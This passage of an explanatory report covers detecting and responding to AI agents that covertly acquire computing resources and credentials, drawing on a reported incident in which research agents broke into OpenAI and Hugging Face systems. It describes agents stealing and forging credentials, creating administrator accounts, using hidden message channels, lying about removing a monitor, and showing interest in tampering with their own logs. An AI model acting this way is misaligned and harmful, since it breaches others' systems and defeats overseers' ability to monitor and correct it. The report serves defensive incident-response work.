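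CISA and its partners draw on real intrusions and their own tests, so their account of what goes wrong is credible. They don't report how much detection improves when an organisation follows their advice, and they say that no solution is foolproof. They also wrote for defenders facing human intruders. An intruder has no approved task on the network, so defenders can treat all of their activity as unwanted. A company's own agent, however, mixes approved and unapproved work in the same session, sometimes using the same command for both.

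### What remains visible when the calls look ordinary

A call lasts a moment, but the resource it creates usually lasts longer. It exists somewhere, costs somebody money and belongs to an account, and the agent gains little from it without using it. Each of these facts can leave a record in a different place from the call:

| Fact about the resource | Where it can appear | When it may not appear |
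|---|---|---|
| It exists | The provider's list of machines, keys and accounts | The agent copied an existing key or opened an account elsewhere |
| It costs money | The bill for a project | The resource is free, or the company was already paying for it |
| It has an owner | The account or project that holds it | The owner is another team, or nobody kept the details current |
| Something uses it | Network traffic, processor load, logins | No sensor covers the machine, or the use resembles approved work |

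None of these records proves much alone. Suppose a company has between 5 and 15 approved machines on any day, with each number equally likely, and one open task for each machine. If an agent adds a surplus machine, the inventory lists between 6 and 16 machines. Only a total of 16 would be impossible on a normal day, so the distance for the inventory is 1/11, or about 0.09. The task list doesn't change, so its distance is zero. But together the two records always show one more machine than there are tasks, which never happens on a normal day, so the distance for the pair is 1.

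Reconciliation depends on this effect, which is weaker in a real inventory because every forgotten test machine makes another unexplained machine less conspicuous.

Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide in these records because they need many machines or a noticeable share of existing ones. But one copied credential can open many systems without adding anything to an inventory or a bill, and it may become visible only when somebody uses it. This is another reason to put credentials first when choosing where to use activation checks and decoys.

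Records of use can also expose an acquisition that adds nothing to an inventory, as the firewall alerts did with ROME's mining.

### How well agents hide what they do

In public cases, agents have often left obvious traces. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six of the agents' pods and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The agents had also set up load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines, in OpenAI's public cloud account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, it learned that investigators there had already found the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account OpenAI had identified.

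AISI describes a similar lack of discretion in one of its own tests. A mistake in the set-up had made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

Rein (2026) writes for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

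There are reasons not to rely on this. Conspicuous cases are more likely to become public, and agents may know their own logs well, particularly if they maintain the logging software. At least 20 per cent of the agents in Greenblatt's data expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own sessions. They were wrong about what the automatic scorer would check. They also weren't trying to fool people, so their carelessness towards human reviewers is weak evidence of what an agent would leave behind if it were trying to.

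In UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found that some of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. This has a more direct effect on monitors that read a model's reasoning than on a provider's list of machines, which doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces, including its reasoning and the record of its actions, as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display this output as security-critical. A reviewer can still learn a lot from a session log, but when it contains an innocent reason for a new machine, the reviewer should check that reason against something the agent couldn't have written, such as the build server's record of whether the build had run out of memory.

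## Investigating an alert and stopping the agent

Suppose an alarm at 14:40 reports that a call from the build agent's address has used another team's key to start machine B. A responder has to check the alarm, find the task and its owner, list everything the agent holds and pause the agent. The responder then revokes credentials, removes machines and accounts, looks for copies and tells anyone affected. This order suits an alert about a plain machine. If the agent has a credential, pausing the agent before finishing the list is safer, because it could use the credential in the meantime.

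### Confirming the alert and finding the owner

The responder should check the alert against records the agent couldn't have written, such as the provider's log. Asking the agent is faster, but its answer may be false. In October, one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied removing a monitor.

Logs can also make an incident look bigger than it was. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the intruder's recorded actions in July failed, and that the intruder made every destructive cloud call in a mode that only simulates the result. An agent gains nothing from a failed call, but the call still shows what the agent was trying to do.

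The investigator can find the engineer who set the task in the authorisation record, and that engineer may be able to explain machine B within a minute. Waiting for an answer is much riskier at three in the morning than in office hours. The engineer may also want the work finished, so someone else needs the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI now plans to decide in advance who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

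### Listing what the agent holds

For the build agent, the list might start like this:

| What the agent may hold | Where to look | How to end its access |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents it started | Agent platform and session log | Pause them too |
| The other team's key | System log and the key's recent calls | Replace the key |
| Machine B | Provider's inventory | Copy the disk, then delete the machine |
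| Temporary credentials from machine B's role | Calls from unfamiliar addresses | Revoke the role's current sessions |
| Scripts set to run later | Both machines' schedulers | Disable them |
| Files and messages in shared stores | The stores' access records | Copy them, then block or delete them |

A provenance log supplies much of this list, but the responder also has to check whether the agent used each item to get other resources. At Hugging Face, the agents' script copied temporary credentials from the servers it ran on and uploaded them to a dataset, so deleting the servers wouldn't have removed those copies. Agents also used a stolen key to add an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. In a case like that, the responder should remove the machine as well as replace the key, because the machine may stay connected after the key is replaced.

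Completing the list takes time, but stopping after the first few items could leave the agent a way to regain access. A sensible compromise is to revoke the credentials with the widest access first, then finish the list while the agent is paused.

### Pausing before the answer is certain

OpenAI's newer rules limit how long staff can deliberate. OpenAI aims for its monitors of agents' written reasoning to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

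Under this rule, staff pause the runs if they are unsure. On July 19, responders began stopping the test runs more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. That alert came from a different monitoring tool, but if the same rule had applied and staff had used both half-hours in full, they would have paused the runs by 13:03. OpenAI's timeline lists the agents' reading of 956 secrets at 14:43, and the agents took full control of an underlying server at 15:59. An earlier pause could therefore have prevented much of what followed, if it had covered all the agents involved.

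The price is interrupted work. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *c* the cost of a needless pause and *L* the damage that a pause prevents in a real case, pausing is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If a needless pause costs $20, the needless pauses caused by the session monitor in the earlier example would cost about $2,200 per real case. Credentials, accounts and new agents can do far more damage than that, so a company could pause the agent immediately when an alert involves one of them, and allow more time to check alerts about plain machines.

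Freezing an agent is usually better than ending its session, because freezing preserves its memory and lets the work resume if it proves legitimate. Evidence can disappear while responders wait. According to OpenAI's timeline, agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on July 19, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

Pausing one agent isn't enough when others share its access. OpenAI blocked the whole ExploitGym test on July 20, and by July 23 it reported having shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind the break-in and of models derived from it. Even so, on July 29 staff shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests by task, type of work or type of agent, which should make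 this kind of search faster.

### Revoking credentials and removing machines

Immediately replacing the key the build agent found locks out the agent but may also break the other team's programs. Waiting until that team has a new key avoids an outage but leaves the old one working in the meantime. An hour's delay may be acceptable if the key can only start small machines, but if it can read customer data, the outage is probably the lesser harm.

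OpenAI's responders had much more to clean up. They shut down the six pods, 311 repositories and 22 administrator accounts early on July 20, and they also blocked two of the routes the agents had used to gain control. One administrator account, created at 16:48 on July 19, lasted until 00:55 the next morning.

Deleting accounts works only if the agent can't make new ones. On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package store used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that they could read without logging in. They used these to make themselves administrators again. As OpenAI points out, agents that could generate new credentials didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server. Responders therefore have to replace the signing key, and any tokens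 it has signed should stop working.

Deleting only the machines that investigators have identified is quick, but it leaves any changes they missed. Rebuilding from clean copies removes more of these changes, but it is slower and may interrupt other work. OpenAI reinstalled the servers it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the entire cluster, its database and its storage. It had already rebuilt the package store on July 6, but less than two days later agents reached the internet through the new version by another route. A rebuild therefore needs to come with tighter limits on network access. On July 20, OpenAI imposed such limits, initially denying these workloads all outbound connections.

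### Copies and material left for other agents

The paused agent may have left behind something that another agent can use. In July, the agents kept files, credentials and attack code in a stranger's account on an outside storage service. OpenAI preserved these files as evidence before removing the public copies. Deleting them immediately would have protected the exposed credentials sooner, but it might have destroyed the clue that later connected the case to Hugging Face.

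Responders should also check files that look trustworthy. Agents had replaced a trusted software image in the package store with their own version under the original name, so a search limited to files with strange names would have missed it. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had run the replacement.

Some of what agents leave behind can end up in a model through training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the improvised message board, and found that training had reinforced unofficial communication between agents. Deleting the messages can't undo the effects of that training. OpenAI moved the affected versions of the model to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. This is expensive for a developer but reasonable after this incident. An ordinary company can't inspect or retrain a supplier's model, so it should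 report the behaviour to the supplier and decide whether to keep using the model.

### How a revoked credential linked two investigations

OpenAI's customer enquiry to Hugging Face on July 17 was too general to give the two companies anything to compare. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) follows OpenAI's later talk at the Black Hat security conference. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

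A matching credential alone wouldn't prove that the same intruder was involved, because the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials, which another attacker could have found. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account, and an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave all three traces.

Companies should exchange specific identifiers early. Hugging Face's public disclosure of July 16 described the intruder's methods but listed no accounts, server addresses or hashes of stolen keys. If Hugging Face had already found the address of the package store, sending it to the owner could have revealed the connection sooner. For long random keys, companies can compare hashes without giving each other a working credential. Sharing hashes of short passwords is less safe because someone could guess a password and check it against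 the hash.

Publishing an account name can warn an intruder or cast suspicion on an innocent person, such as the owner of the storage account in this case, whose credentials had leaked. Security teams can avoid most of this risk by sharing the name privately with each other.

Companies other than the two that made the connection also needed to know about the incident. The Decoder reports that it compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI also had to tell the maker of its package store about flaws that could affect other customers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, a day after finding the link, when much of the investigation still remained. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI to release the details so others could study them.

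### AI agents as investigators

After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, which kept the credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face summary that groups about 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters. The actions span about four and a half days, longer than the two and a half in The Decoder's account, and include steps on outside systems. Hugging Face had recovered many of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox they used as a base, and compared them with its own records. It concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently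 related to the hacking test, and some records of search queries. A company needs to know what data was accessed before it can tell customers whether the incident affected them.

AI analysis can also mislead investigators. Greenblatt and two METR colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts from the same incident, many of them millions of tokens long. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, one failed to make clear that a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious.

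The investigators analyzed the break-in with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in it, and they couldn't rule out that the model had lied. They still judged that they couldn't have done the work in the available time without AI. Using a different model and checking its main findings against the original records would reduce the risk of being misled, but not remove it.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud machines, along with alerts from a security product. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts, so the models had to search for the rest. The test suits covert resource acquisition fairly well because eight of the ten attacks hijacked the machine's computing power.

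Each model had to report what had happened and plan the repairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0 per cent for finding problems and 65.7 per cent for planning repairs. Those scores are averages over nine machines because it refused to work on the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 per cent for finding problems and 36.0 per cent for planning repairs. No model fully handled any of the ten machines.

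The models usually proposed the obvious first repair, such as stopping a malicious program, but often omitted replacing leaked credentials, blocking the intruder's outgoing connection or checking that the business service still worked. A responder who followed such a plan could delete machine B and leave the other team's key in use.

Models were also worse at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder return, such as scheduled tasks and extra accounts, scoring 58.8 per cent on average compared with 75.4 per cent for malicious files, programs and network addresses. AI models also did the scoring, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may well do better. In the meantime, a fixed list of follow-up steps that a person signs off would catch many of these omissions with little effort.

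### What outsiders can see

Researchers, journalists and regulators normally have to rely on what the company tells them. In their June study of open-source intelligence, Bollinger and colleagues concluded that outsiders without privileged access have no realistic way to observe a company's cloud-hosted agents. Some model providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely. Outsiders may still find an exposed dashboard or a log that someone published by mistake.

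Bollinger and colleagues group the traces by who can access them. Anyone can search public code and incident databases, but only those with access to a platform or network can observe network patterns. The most detailed records require internal access or legal process. The strongest signal they identify is traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, but ordinary software developers produce so much of this traffic that an agent would stand out only by unusual volume or timing. The traffic also doesn't show what an agent has acquired.

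The July break-in left more public evidence than their general conclusion might suggest. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers through a dataset that was public at the time, and a script checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds. An outsider could have opened the dataset, but would have needed a reason to look there and further evidence to connect it with OpenAI. One interviewee in the June study similarly said that some traces may be visible only to the victim.

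### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's acquisition of an extra machine wouldn't normally meet this definition.

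Other EU duties apply whether or not an AI agent caused the damage. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the organisations it covers, including many cloud providers, to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An organisation may therefore have to file its first report before it knows everything the agent took.

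California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, 2025). According to O'Melveny, large developers must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and each violation of the law can cost them up to $1 million. Since the 15 days run from discovery, a developer that takes 54 days to notice a breach, as OpenAI may have done in the Medicare case, would still have 15 days to report it.

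The July break-in did not trigger this duty. Mission Local reports that an official from the emergency services office told an August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A company that only uses somebody else's model isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't require it to report what its agents do. However, if an agent exposes personal data, state breach laws may require the company to notify the people affected.

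Even when a developer reports an incident under SB 53, the public may learn little about it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved a frontier model, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the information.
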